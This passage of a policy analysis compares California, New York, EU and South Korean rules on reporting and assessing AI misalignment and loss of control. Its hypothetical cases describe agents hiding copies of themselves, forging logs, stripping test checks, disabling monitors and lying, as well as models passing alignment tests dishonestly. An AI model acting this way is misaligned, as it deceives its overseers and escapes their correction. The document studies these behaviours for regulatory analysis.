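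The five-day rule covers a model that copies its own weights to an outside machine without deceiving or hurting anyone, a case that SB 53 omits. The glossary defines exfiltration to include "access or transfer", so the rule might also cover an agent that only opened the protected file, if the breach was serious. The 15-day rule would similarly cover the agent that locked out its operators and ruined $900 million of equipment.

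Article 3(49) of the Act also defines a serious incident by its outcome, but its list of outcomes omits cybersecurity breaches, and the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's. A developer could therefore argue that an escape that harmed nobody was not a serious incident. The Commission could reply that the weights are valuable property, or that the developer, by signing the Code, agreed to a timetable that mentions this very event. The second reply would not work against a company that never signed.

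If an agent forged its logs to hide a skipped step, that would probably not be a serious incident under either text. It might be a "near miss", which the glossary defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting period of their own, but the developer must update its Model Report if one materially undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. The AI Office may therefore learn of some misalignment that has caused no harm, though later and in less detail than it would learn of an escape.

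### What is binding, and on whom

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 of the Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk. It requires them to evaluate their models, report serious incidents, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). Once a European harmonised standard exists, providers will be able to comply by following it instead of the Code.

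The Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks "including their sources", and the Code identifies misalignment as a possible source. The Commission could therefore argue that a provider breaches Article 55 if it ignores its model's tendency to hide copies of itself, even if the provider has not signed the Code. Recital 110 would support this argument because it links problems of control to alignment. A non-signatory could answer that the Code's list does not bind it, but it would still need to explain how it had assessed loss of control without looking at what its model tends to do.

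Signatories to codes of practice have only limited protection. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes in a recital that these codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity. The Commission can therefore find that a signatory has breached Article 55 without rebutting a presumption that the signatory complied.

The European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Its *Article 101* page gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a provider that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not in itself grounds for a fine, but the Commission must take such commitments into account when setting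 the amount.

The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", which it has held with providers since 2025. Signatories also have a Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that tries to ensure they apply the Code consistently. A developer can ask the Taskforce how many hidden copies are too many, but outsiders may not learn the answer.

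By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon and Mistral AI but not DeepSeek or Alibaba. Many of them may have no model with systemic risk, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out these assessments. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 providers.

### How the drafts changed

The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk and dropped the second draft's performance indicators. The final chapter has ten commitments.

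Loss of control was one of the main risk categories by the third draft. The *Safety and Security Framework*, a template that the evaluation organisation METR based mainly on that draft, lists it with the same three other categories as the final Code. METR's (2025) revision for the final text keeps all four. So the drafters kept loss of control on the core list even as they reduced the number of commitments.

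### Objections to the European approach

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (2025) argues that the AI Act assumes human oversight is effective without offering evidence or clearly defining what oversight requires, and that the Code does not fill the gap. This is largely right about oversight, since the Code lists the "level of human oversight" as a factor that can affect risk but does not specify how much is enough. The criticism is less persuasive for loss of control, because the definition names three abilities that an evaluator can test separately, by telling the server agent to change its task, trying to retrain it, and trying to shut it down.

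The definition sets no minimum duration or extent for a loss of control. It could cover both an agent that resists shutdown for ten minutes on an isolated test machine and one that nobody can ever remove from the internet. Apollo Research's complaint that policymakers lack an actionable understanding of the term is therefore still partly justified. Apollo proposed its own classification in response. Under the Code, signatories have to draw these distinctions through their risk tiers, and two developers may draw them quite differently.

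Inference Magazine's *The uphill battle to “mitigate the risks”* argues that finding out what a model could do used to take little time or computing power, but is starting to take more. The problem is probably worse for misalignment, because detecting a tendency that appears once in 200 long tasks takes hundreds of such tasks. The Code allows lighter tests between full assessments and requires effort in proportion to the risk. These provisions save money, but they also give a developer some room to stop testing before it finds anything.

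The AI Office also needs people who can tell whether a report is convincing. In their statement, the chairs recommended expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 staff, paying technical experts well above normal government rates, and reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, since existing legal protections were limited. A Model Report on the server agent might be several hundred pages long and describe the hidden copies in a single paragraph, which an employee who had seen the copies could point out to the AI Office.

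## Korea's computing threshold and general duty to manage risk

South Korea bases its rules for the most powerful AI systems on Article 32 of the AI Basic Act, a single short article that Park (2026) translates in full in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*. The article applies to the operator of an AI system trained with at least a set amount of computing. The operator must identify, assess and mitigate risks "throughout the entire AI lifecycle", establish a risk management system that monitors and responds to "AI-related safety accidents", and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT, who specifies the details by notice. The article does not mention alignment, loss of control or catastrophe.

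Article 32 is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because it requires risks to be mitigated, although it doesn't specify how much mitigation is enough. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it mitigates catastrophic risks and then follow that description.

Park traces the article to the Bletchley Declaration, to the declaration that followed the Seoul summit in 2024, and partly to SB 1047. The article omits Bletchley's phrase about alignment with human intent and SB 1047's reference to incidents in which a model acts other than at a user's request. Loss of control was still part of the reason for the duty. According to 경향신문's *22일 세계 첫 ‘AI 기본법’ 전면 시행…‘미완의 출발’*, a report on the Act's first day in force, the duty guards against the possibility that highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable and causes serious harm to society. In ZDNet Korea's *글로벌진출 위해 AI신뢰 갖춰야...정부, 기업 지원하겠다*, Ryu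 Je-myung, a vice minister at the Ministry of Science and ICT, similarly called the duty a preparation for the sudden arrival of superintelligence.

### The three conditions in the Enforcement Decree

Article 24 of the Act's presidential decree, called the Enforcement Decree, limits the duty to systems that meet three conditions together:

- training took at least 10^26 floating-point operations in total;
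- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology; and
- its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The computing figure is the same as in the American state laws, but Park points out that the Decree applies it to AI systems in general, not only to general-purpose models. The condition about technology probably excludes very little at first, since hardly anyone would use that much computing on outdated methods, but it could matter later. A system that was state of the art in 2026 might not be in 2029, and its operator could then argue that the duty had lapsed, even if millions of people still used the system and it had the same bad tendencies.

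The condition about impact is somewhat circular, because an operator has to assess its system's risk to find out whether it must assess that risk. For example, the server agent from the previous section occasionally hid a copy of itself when told to retire a machine. A developer that had never tested for this might sincerely conclude that its agent posed no broad risk, and so that the developer had no duty to test. The ministry could reply that any system with that many users and permissions could have a broad impact, and this seems the better reading.

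In Park's translation, Article 32 leaves only the computing threshold to the Decree. The government added the other two conditions itself, so it could presumably remove them without a new statute.

### Which models meet the threshold

In January 2026 the government told 경향신문 that no model anywhere in the world had reached the threshold, and Ryu wrote that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 operations existed yet. SBS's *AI 기본법 시행 앞두고…정부 "규제보다 진흥* reports more cautiously that "effectively" no model was immediately subject to the duty, and that the ministry would also weigh a system's design goals and risk.

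The stronger claim is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Park cites estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI that training took 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, five times and nearly four times the threshold. He calls such figures speculative, but both models were already available in 2025, and the government could be right only if the estimates were far too high. The government may have meant that no model met all three conditions, which is a judgement about risk and much harder to check.

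Park adds that no Korean model reaches the threshold. The duty therefore applies to a few American companies at most. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign operator with no office in Korea must appoint a local representative if it is large enough, for example with at least a million daily users there.

### The draft notice

The ministry's notice defines the general terms of Article 32. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, commented on a draft on 24 August 2026 (BSA, 2026). It is unclear whether the ministry has since adopted the notice.

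The draft defines "risk" as the possibility that AI will infringe someone's life, bodily safety or fundamental rights at any point in its life cycle, together with the severity of the potential harm. An "AI-related safety accident" occurs when an AI failure or a similar cause makes such a risk materialise or seriously harms public safety.

Two parts of the accident definition fit misalignment poorly. The Korean word for "failure" (장애) suggests a breakdown or an outage, but a misaligned agent may be working exactly as its training shaped it. The words "or something like it" probably cover that case. It is also unclear when a risk has materialised, since a risk is itself a possibility. If the server agent hides a copy on a hospital's network, harm becomes possible, and on a literal reading that might be enough. The more natural reading is that someone's safety or rights must have suffered,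 so an escape that hurt nobody would not be an accident.

An operator must report an accident within 24 hours of learning of it. It must describe its initial response within seven days of that first report. Within 15 days of the first report, it must also give the cause, the extent of the damage, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a recurrence. For example, a company that learns of an accident on 5 April and reports it on 6 April must file its next two reports by 13 April and 21 April. The ministry's September 2025 draft was more lenient and allowed seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

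The draft also allows a company to come under Article 32 by modifying someone else's system. All training counts towards the total, including fine-tuning and the preparation of data, apart from computing that did not substantially improve performance. If a developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and a customer fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24, then

total = 9.6 × 10^25 + 0.5 × 10^25 = 1.01 × 10^26

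and the customer has a system above the threshold. If its change was substantial and the system meets the other conditions, the customer takes on the whole duty while the original developer has none.

### The safety guideline

A safety guideline ranks below the notice. The ministry assigned it to the Korean AI Safety Institute and published it on the day the Act took effect. It is unclear whether the guideline names loss of control (통제 상실). Park describes it as imposing "broad and ambiguous obligations" but does not use the phrase. Baker Botts' account of the 2025 drafts comes closest with "autonomy", which it lists as a risk alongside bias, misuse and transparency. The guideline would not be binding even if it did name loss of control, but it would help an official who wanted to ask why a company had ignored the subject.

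The phrase is familiar in Korean policy circles. 유, 노 and colleagues at the Software Policy & Research Institute used it when they reported experts' fears about superintelligence. The Safety Institute (인공지능안전연구소) has also published a Korean guide to the EU's Code of Practice, announced in *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026). The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control, and a company that has already done so for the EU will probably reuse the assessment in Korea. The Code may therefore shape how operators apply Article 32 more than any Korean text does.

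### What the open wording gains and loses

The draft's definition of risk could cover a good deal of misalignment that the American definitions miss. Suppose a large employer uses a frontier model to screen job applicants and instructs it to ignore their sex. The model learns to reject women anyway and gives a plausible but false reason each time. Nobody dies, and the losses are far below California's billion-dollar threshold. But the Korean Constitution protects equality and the choice of occupation, so the behaviour falls within the draft's definition of risk, and the first rejections arguably already count as an accident.

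The Act's separate rules on "high-impact" AI list hiring as one of their areas, but they might not help these women. A ministry official told 경향신문 that a hiring system is not high-impact if the personnel department makes the final decision, even if it follows the AI's recommendation. Park also criticises the rules for mostly protecting "users", which the ministry takes to mean the company that buys the system, not the applicants being assessed. The draft notice avoids this mistake by defining risk in terms of harm to people in general.

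Korea's draft would also cover the payments model that stole $40 million from each of 30 companies more easily than California's law would, because property is a constitutional right in Korea and the draft neither sets a minimum loss nor requires the harm to come from a single incident. The operator's best argument against coverage might be that the draft refers to people, and companies are not people in the ordinary sense.

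The wording contains no instruction to look for misalignment. An operator could submit a thorough assessment of data leaks, biased outputs and service outages without ever checking whether its model deceives its supervisors, and the ministry would struggle to identify a provision of the Act that the operator had broken. A signatory to the European Code would have to explain the same omission, because the Code lists deception and misalignment among the things to consider.

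The gap is widest for behaviour that warns of a problem but does no harm itself. The research agent that forged its logs to hide a skipped step did not infringe anyone's life, safety or rights. The duty to identify risks over the whole life cycle is broad enough to require its operator to investigate further, but a company that regards the forgery as a minor software fault can interpret the duty as requiring no further investigation.

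### The dispute over vagueness

BSA argues that neither definition is specific enough. It asks whether an infringement of bodily safety requires physical injury and, if so, how severe the injury must be. It also points out that the constitutional rights in question include privacy, free expression and property, so a company can't tell which infringements are serious enough to report. BSA predicts that companies will report too much and that officials will have to search for real dangers among reports of trivial errors. It wants the ministry to define both terms by concrete harms such as death, serious injury or property damage above a set amount.

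Its best argument is that an operator who must report every risk that materialises has a reason to identify fewer risks. California's foreseeability requirement similarly gives developers a reason not to test.

The draft is probably less vague than BSA suggests. BSA accepts that a reportable accident must meet a high standard of severity, which excludes most wrong answers from a chatbot. The duty also falls on very few companies, which can afford lawyers and can ask the ministry what the duty means. More importantly, BSA's remedy would remove the main advantage of the Korean approach. If "risk" meant only death, serious injury and large losses, an operator would no longer have to consider the hiring model that rejects women.

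BSA's objection is much stronger against the definition of an accident than against the definition of risk. A company can reasonably look for many kinds of danger while reporting only the serious ones. The ministry could therefore keep the broad definition of risk for assessments and add examples and a severity threshold for reports. It could also require a report when a model deceives its operator or escapes the operator's control, even if no harm follows, since these events are easier to recognise than a serious infringement of a fundamental right.

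BSA contrasts the 24-hour rule with the longer reporting periods in California and the EU. This contrast is fair for the final report, because 15 days is a short time to find out why a model misbehaved and the European Code allows much longer. The contrast is weaker for the first report, since California and the Code also set very short periods for the most urgent cases. BSA also wants the period to start only once a company has confirmed an accident, which would reward companies for investigating slowly. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would be a sensible compromise.

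BSA asks the ministry to state that Article 32 covers models and not systems, and to hold a company that modifies a model responsible only for the risks of its own changes. Its concern about fairness is reasonable, since a customer that fine-tunes a model usually can't inspect the original training data. But an agent's tendencies may appear only once it has tools and permissions, and they may come from the original training and the fine-tuning together. If each company were responsible only for its own contribution, perhaps nobody would test the finished agent, even though testing what it does requires no access to the training data.

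Others object to the threshold itself. 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* that computing thresholds and similar reporting duties add paperwork without making companies more accountable. Park thinks the threshold needs reconsidering because a model's abilities now also depend on how much computing it uses when it runs. Both criticisms seem right about what the threshold measures, but neither provides a better way to decide who should look for misalignment.

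### Enforcement and the grace period

The ministry can order an operator to correct a violation or suspend its service. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000; California's is 50 times as high. For a company the size of OpenAI, only the suspension order is likely to matter.

Even these powers are mostly on hold. ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* reports that for at least a year from 22 January 2026, the ministry will investigate and impose fines only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. The duty is meant to prevent harm, but during this period an operator that never looks for misalignment is unlikely to be investigated or fined until its model has seriously hurt someone.

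Enforcement seems unlikely to become aggressive when the grace period ends. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said in September that Korea was in no position to slow down AI development, according to 서울신문's *생명·안전 침해 땐 ‘AI 책임’ 부과… “한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다* (2026). 박's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026) reports that the ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust next year, against more than 6 trillion on performance and infrastructure.

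The law itself may change first. A study group that the ministry launched in March 2026 is reviewing the Act. BSA, a member, expects the group to consider the computing threshold and who should bear the duty, and wants the ministry to delay the notice until the group has finished. Members of the National Assembly have also introduced amendments, which 안 (2026) summarises in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. A bill from Kim Sung-won would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety.

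Kim Hyun's bill is more relevant to misalignment. It would require operators to set the limits of an AI agent's authority in advance and to manage the risk of malfunctions when the agent connects to outside systems. An operator that had written down those limits could check its logs for every time the agent exceeded them. This would not catch an agent that did harm within its permissions, but it would give the operator something specific to look for, which Article 32 does not.

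## How developers' own documents fill in the legal terms

South Korea's Article 32 leaves an operator largely free to decide which risks to look for. SB 53 gives a large developer much the same freedom, but requires it to write down, publish and follow its decisions. A company that defines misalignment in its framework can therefore face a penalty for ignoring that definition, even though the statute never uses the word.

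### From company policy to legal duty

The coding agent in the earlier example strips the checks out of software tests in 5% of runs. Under a hypothetical rule in its developer's frontier AI framework, the company treats any agent that tampers with tests or monitors in more than 1% of runs as a loss-of-control risk, and a human must review every change that agent makes to the company's own code.

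SB 53 did not require the developer to write that rule, because the thresholds it mandates are for capabilities. But the rule is binding once it is in the framework. The agent's rate is 5%, five times the limit. If engineers accept its changes without reviewing them, the company has broken its framework, and the Attorney General can sue without proving that anyone was hurt or that the agent was "evading the control" of anyone.

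The company's lawyers might reply that SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and that a rule about software tests is unrelated to catastrophes. That argument could work for a promise about the chatbot's politeness, but it is weaker here because the company listed tampering as a loss-of-control risk.

The company also must not make a materially false or misleading claim that it followed the rule, with the usual exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The exception covers only statements, so a company that honestly misreads its own framework and breaks it as a result has no such defence in the text.

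The company can easily change the rule. It could raise the limit from 1% to 10%, and if the change is material, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Nobody has to approve the change or find the justification convincing. If the company changes the limit on 1 March, releases a model on 5 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March, it is unclear which limit applied at release. The old limit, which was still the published one, seems the better answer, since otherwise a company could excuse almost any breach by producing an amendment that nobody had seen.

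A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. That version would help the Attorney General if a dispute reached court.

### Which document is binding

In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major AI company to explain in detail how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and "the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control". The framework is separate from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company said would remain voluntary.

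According to Anthropic's page on its commitments, its voluntary policy has thresholds for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", while its compliance framework assesses sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy would not in itself violate SB 53, but falsely claiming to have kept it might, because the law also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

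Anthropic's voluntary policy has changed quickly. Early in 2026 it still required the company to make an "affirmative case" about misalignment once a model could automate enough AI research. Anthropic decided on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but conceded that this was becoming hard to show and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect two weeks later and introduced Risk Reports that cover all of Anthropic's deployed models.

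Three more versions followed by the end of May. One clarified that Anthropic may pause development even where the policy doesn't require it. Nobody could enforce that sentence even if it were in the compliance framework, because it doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing. Another version let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

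Anthropic has also proposed that Congress require developers to publish a framework covering, among other things, "harms from misaligned model autonomy". So at least one large developer thinks a statute could use the word "misaligned".

### Five companies' terms

The other companies' documents differ in what they measure. Future AGI, which sells software for evaluating AI, summarises OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, describes thresholds that match Meta's and xAI's. The Meta and xAI entries below date from November 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and either company may have replaced its document since then.

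| Company | Document | Term closest to misalignment | Threshold or test | Stated response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53; Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary | "AI sabotage and loss of control"; "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" in the voluntary policy | Tiers of capability; an overall risk rating in the Risk Reports | Mitigations linked to the assessment |
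| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards, all "research categories" | "High" and "Critical" levels for other categories, such as cybersecurity | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | Misalignment, including resistance to shutdown | "Critical Capability Levels" | Mitigations linked to the level |
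| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | None in the general thresholds | How far a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophic scenario | Release, do not release, or stop development |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Loss of control | Dishonesty in fewer than half of cases on the MASK benchmark | Keep the rate below the limit |

Of these tests, xAI's is the easiest to enforce. It uses MASK, which measures how often a model says things it doesn't believe when a prompt gives it a reason to lie. A model passes if it lies on fewer than half the questions, and an official could repeat the test to check the result. But most people wouldn't call a model safe if it lied 49.9% of the time. The test also measures honesty rather than control. A model could lie about sales figures and still shut down on request, or it could say honestly that it refuses to shut down.

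Meta's levels are based on how much a model helps someone carry out a catastrophic plan. Such "uplift" normally assumes that a person has the plan, as SB 1047's early drafts did. A model that did something terrible on its own initiative might reach Meta's "critical" level, but nothing in the wording calls for looking for it.

OpenAI's framework names several behaviours that an alignment researcher would recognise, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards. According to Future AGI's summary, though, the High and Critical levels apply to the "tracked" categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement), while these behaviours are in a separate group for research. If so, a model's tendency to undermine its safeguards would not by itself trigger the promises attached to those levels. It could still be a condition of another promise, which is roughly what happened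 with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How Anthropic rated Claude Opus 5.5

SB 53 allows a developer to publish its transparency report as part of a system card, the long document that usually accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The card's summary refers readers to the company's August Risk Report for the reasons.

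The rating therefore rests on an argument that Anthropic made before it released this model. To judge by its table of contents, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Mythos 5 and a model called only "Model 2", with a separate section on the others. It makes eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing.
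2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is unknown and "pervasive", meaning that it affects the model's behaviour generally, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent one from unknown pervasive misalignment.
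7. Anthropic has considered the threats well enough.
8. The risk that someone has deliberately engineered misalignment into a model is low.

The third claim matters most because, if it is wrong, the sixth offers only modest protection. Anthropic supports the third claim with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the training that these particular models received, and its tests of their alignment. It describes unknown pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, and concludes that it is "very unlikely" overall. That conclusion is reasonable if a flaw in one kind of evidence would not also affect the others. But if a model recognised when it was being tested, the alignment tests would be weaker evidence, and if earlier models had done the same, Anthropic's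 experience with them would be weaker evidence too.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. The figures are invented, and only the structure resembles Anthropic's argument:

risk = chance of strong covert abilities × chance of hidden misalignment × chance that safeguards fail

If the three chances are 20%, 2% and 25% and don't affect each other, the risk is 0.1%. But a model that is good at hiding things is also more likely to have passed its alignment tests dishonestly and to slip past a monitor. If the second and third chances are 10% and 50% for such a model, the risk rises tenfold to 1%. Anthropic lists limitations of this sort, including that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

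The rating has also changed. In June, the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 rated alignment risk "low" in its summary and "very low" in the body, and Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relied on a comparison with Fable 5, which found that the new model was no more capable overall and showed "no new concerning alignment properties". By 1 September, the rating had risen to "low" in the card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

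Opus 5.5 kept that rating even though it behaved better than its predecessors in some tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best results so far on an automated audit that puts models through thousands of simulated scenarios. The new model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed the limits it had been given or do things that are hard to reverse. A better audit result doesn't necessarily change the rating, which also depends on how far Anthropic trusts those tests and its safeguards.

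The audit also doesn't establish whose intentions the model follows. In separate agent tests, without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Outsiders can check some of this by looking for gaps in the argument, testing the released model, and comparing documents, which is how a reader could have found the discrepancy in June. METR and another outside evaluator, Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The card's summary cites external testing to support its finding on automated AI research, but not to support the misalignment rating. Anthropic's safety staff also had Claude review the risk assessment. A critical review would be informative, but approval would be weak evidence on the main question, since a misaligned model would have a reason to approve.

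Outsiders would find it much harder to check the evidence from inside the company, such as how Anthropic trained the models and how well its monitors work. The public version of the Risk Report also has redactions. A one-word rating is difficult to prove false. If a model rated "low" caused a disaster the following month, the Attorney General would have to show that the rating was misleading when Anthropic published it, and that it was unreasonable or not made in good faith. Anthropic could plausibly answer that the disaster was bad luck.

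### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote in the system card that this meant "activating the associated safeguards", but that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold.

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's measures for the release included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced features. These mainly make it harder for people to misuse the model. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, argued that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself.

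*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the allegation. The Midas Project said that GPT-5.3-Codex's High cybersecurity rating triggered a requirement for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before releasing the model. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were required only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the model lacked this ability.

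A court that accepted the Midas Project's reading would only have to find out whether the safeguards existed. If it accepted OpenAI's, it would first have to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to need them, and OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure that. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

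OpenAI's reading makes some sense as policy, because a model that can hack but loses track of its work after ten minutes is less likely to do serious damage on its own. But the legal question is what OpenAI had promised in its framework before the release. OpenAI explained its interpretation in the system card it published with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the original wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

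SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they tend to read unclear penal laws in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI. The contract approach seems more suitable because OpenAI chose the words and could have changed them at any time. The good-faith exception would protect OpenAI's public statements about its compliance if they were reasonable, but it would not protect OpenAI for failing to apply safeguards the framework required.

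One argument favours some leniency. OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution, without being sure that it deserved the rating. If a cautious rating brings legal duties that a lower one would have avoided, companies will have a reason to rate their models less cautiously.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. At that point the allegation was untested, and no court had ruled on how to interpret a developer's framework.

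### Whether companies should write the standard

The Midas Project complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that AI companies judge themselves against "largely inadequate" standards that they also write. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Nolan that SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan, which the company chooses and can change as needed but must not violate or lie about.

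He is right about how little the law demands. The law also gives companies a reason to promise less. The developer with the 1% limit on tampering can break its framework by failing to review some code, while a competitor that promises only to "monitor agent behaviour appropriately" can hardly break its own. Anthropic's decision to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy separate from its compliance framework is consistent with this incentive, though Anthropic also wanted a policy that could go beyond what regulators require.

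Anthropic defends the law on the grounds that companies can no longer quietly abandon their commitments. Some evidence supports this. The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was possible only because OpenAI had published a framework that outsiders could compare with the model's system card. Outsiders used the framework again in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Calvin asked in Fortune (2026) whether an internal model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and whether OpenAI would have the safeguards for that level in place before it continued. A company can ignore such questions from an advocacy group, but the Attorney General can take the company to court over them.

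Published standards are harder to compare than this defence suggests. xAI's limit of one lie in two cases and Anthropic's rating of "low" don't measure the same thing, so comparing them doesn't show which company accepts more risk. The legislature could fix much of this without defining misalignment, by requiring every framework to name the tendencies the company tests for, the rate that would trigger a response, and what that response would be. Companies would still choose the numbers, but a limit of 50% would look bad next to a competitor's limit of 1%, and an official could tell when either company had exceeded its limit.

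## Which kinds of misalignment the definitions cover

A large developer can bring misalignment within SB 53 by including it in its own framework, but the statute does not require this. Six hypothetical cases show what each regime covers when a developer has made no such commitment.

- Cheating: a coding agent strips the checks out of a hobby project's tests so that they pass, and the owner loses an afternoon.
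- Hidden tendency: because of something in its training, a model will plant a fault in any power company's software it works on after 2028. It hasn't done so yet, and nobody knows that it will.
- Staged deception: in a test designed to tempt it, a model switches off its monitor and lies about it. It has never done this in real work.
- Loyal model: a developer tells its chatbot to turn 100 million users against a proposed tax on data centres, and to deny doing so. The chatbot obeys perfectly.
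- Gradual handover: a country's banks let a model approve loans and check fewer of its decisions every year, until hardly anyone could do the job without it.
- Control lost without misalignment: thieves copy a model's weights, or a network fault cuts engineers off for six hours from an agent that runs a water plant's pumps. The agent keeps following its last instructions exactly and floods a street.

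The models in the first three cases are misaligned in the ordinary sense. The chatbot is aligned with its developer's intent but misaligned with most people's values. The last two cases may not involve a misaligned model, although many people who worry about losing control of AI would have them in mind.

### How the cases come out

The table assumes that the model exceeds every computing threshold, that its developer is large and has signed the EU Code, that Korea's other conditions are met, and that Korea has adopted its draft notice. "Assess" means the developer must examine the risk beforehand, and "report" means it must tell the authorities about the event afterwards. California and New York share a column because their definitions are almost identical.

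| Case | California and New York | EU Act and Code | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheating** | Assess: no. Report: no. | Assess: only as evidence of a tendency. Report: no. | Assess: no. Report: no. |
| **Hidden tendency** | Assess: only if a catastrophe is foreseeable. Report: no. | Assess: yes, including tests of propensities. Report: no. | Assess: in principle, but with no instruction to test for it. Report: no. |
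| **Staged deception** | Assess: only if it bears on a catastrophe. Report: no. | Assess: yes. Report: not as an incident, but it belongs in the Model Report. | Assess: probably. Report: no. |
| **Loyal model** | Assess: no. Report: no. | Assess: yes, as harmful manipulation. Report: only after serious harm or a breach of protected rights. | Assess: if it threatens a constitutional right. Report: arguably, once it infringes one. |
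| **Gradual handover** | Assess: no. Report: no. | Assess: possibly. Report: no. |
| **Stolen weights** | Assess: if the theft could lead to a listed catastrophe. Report: only after a death or injury. | Assess: yes. Report: within five days, if the breach is serious. | Assess: if it threatens safety or rights. Report: only after harm. |
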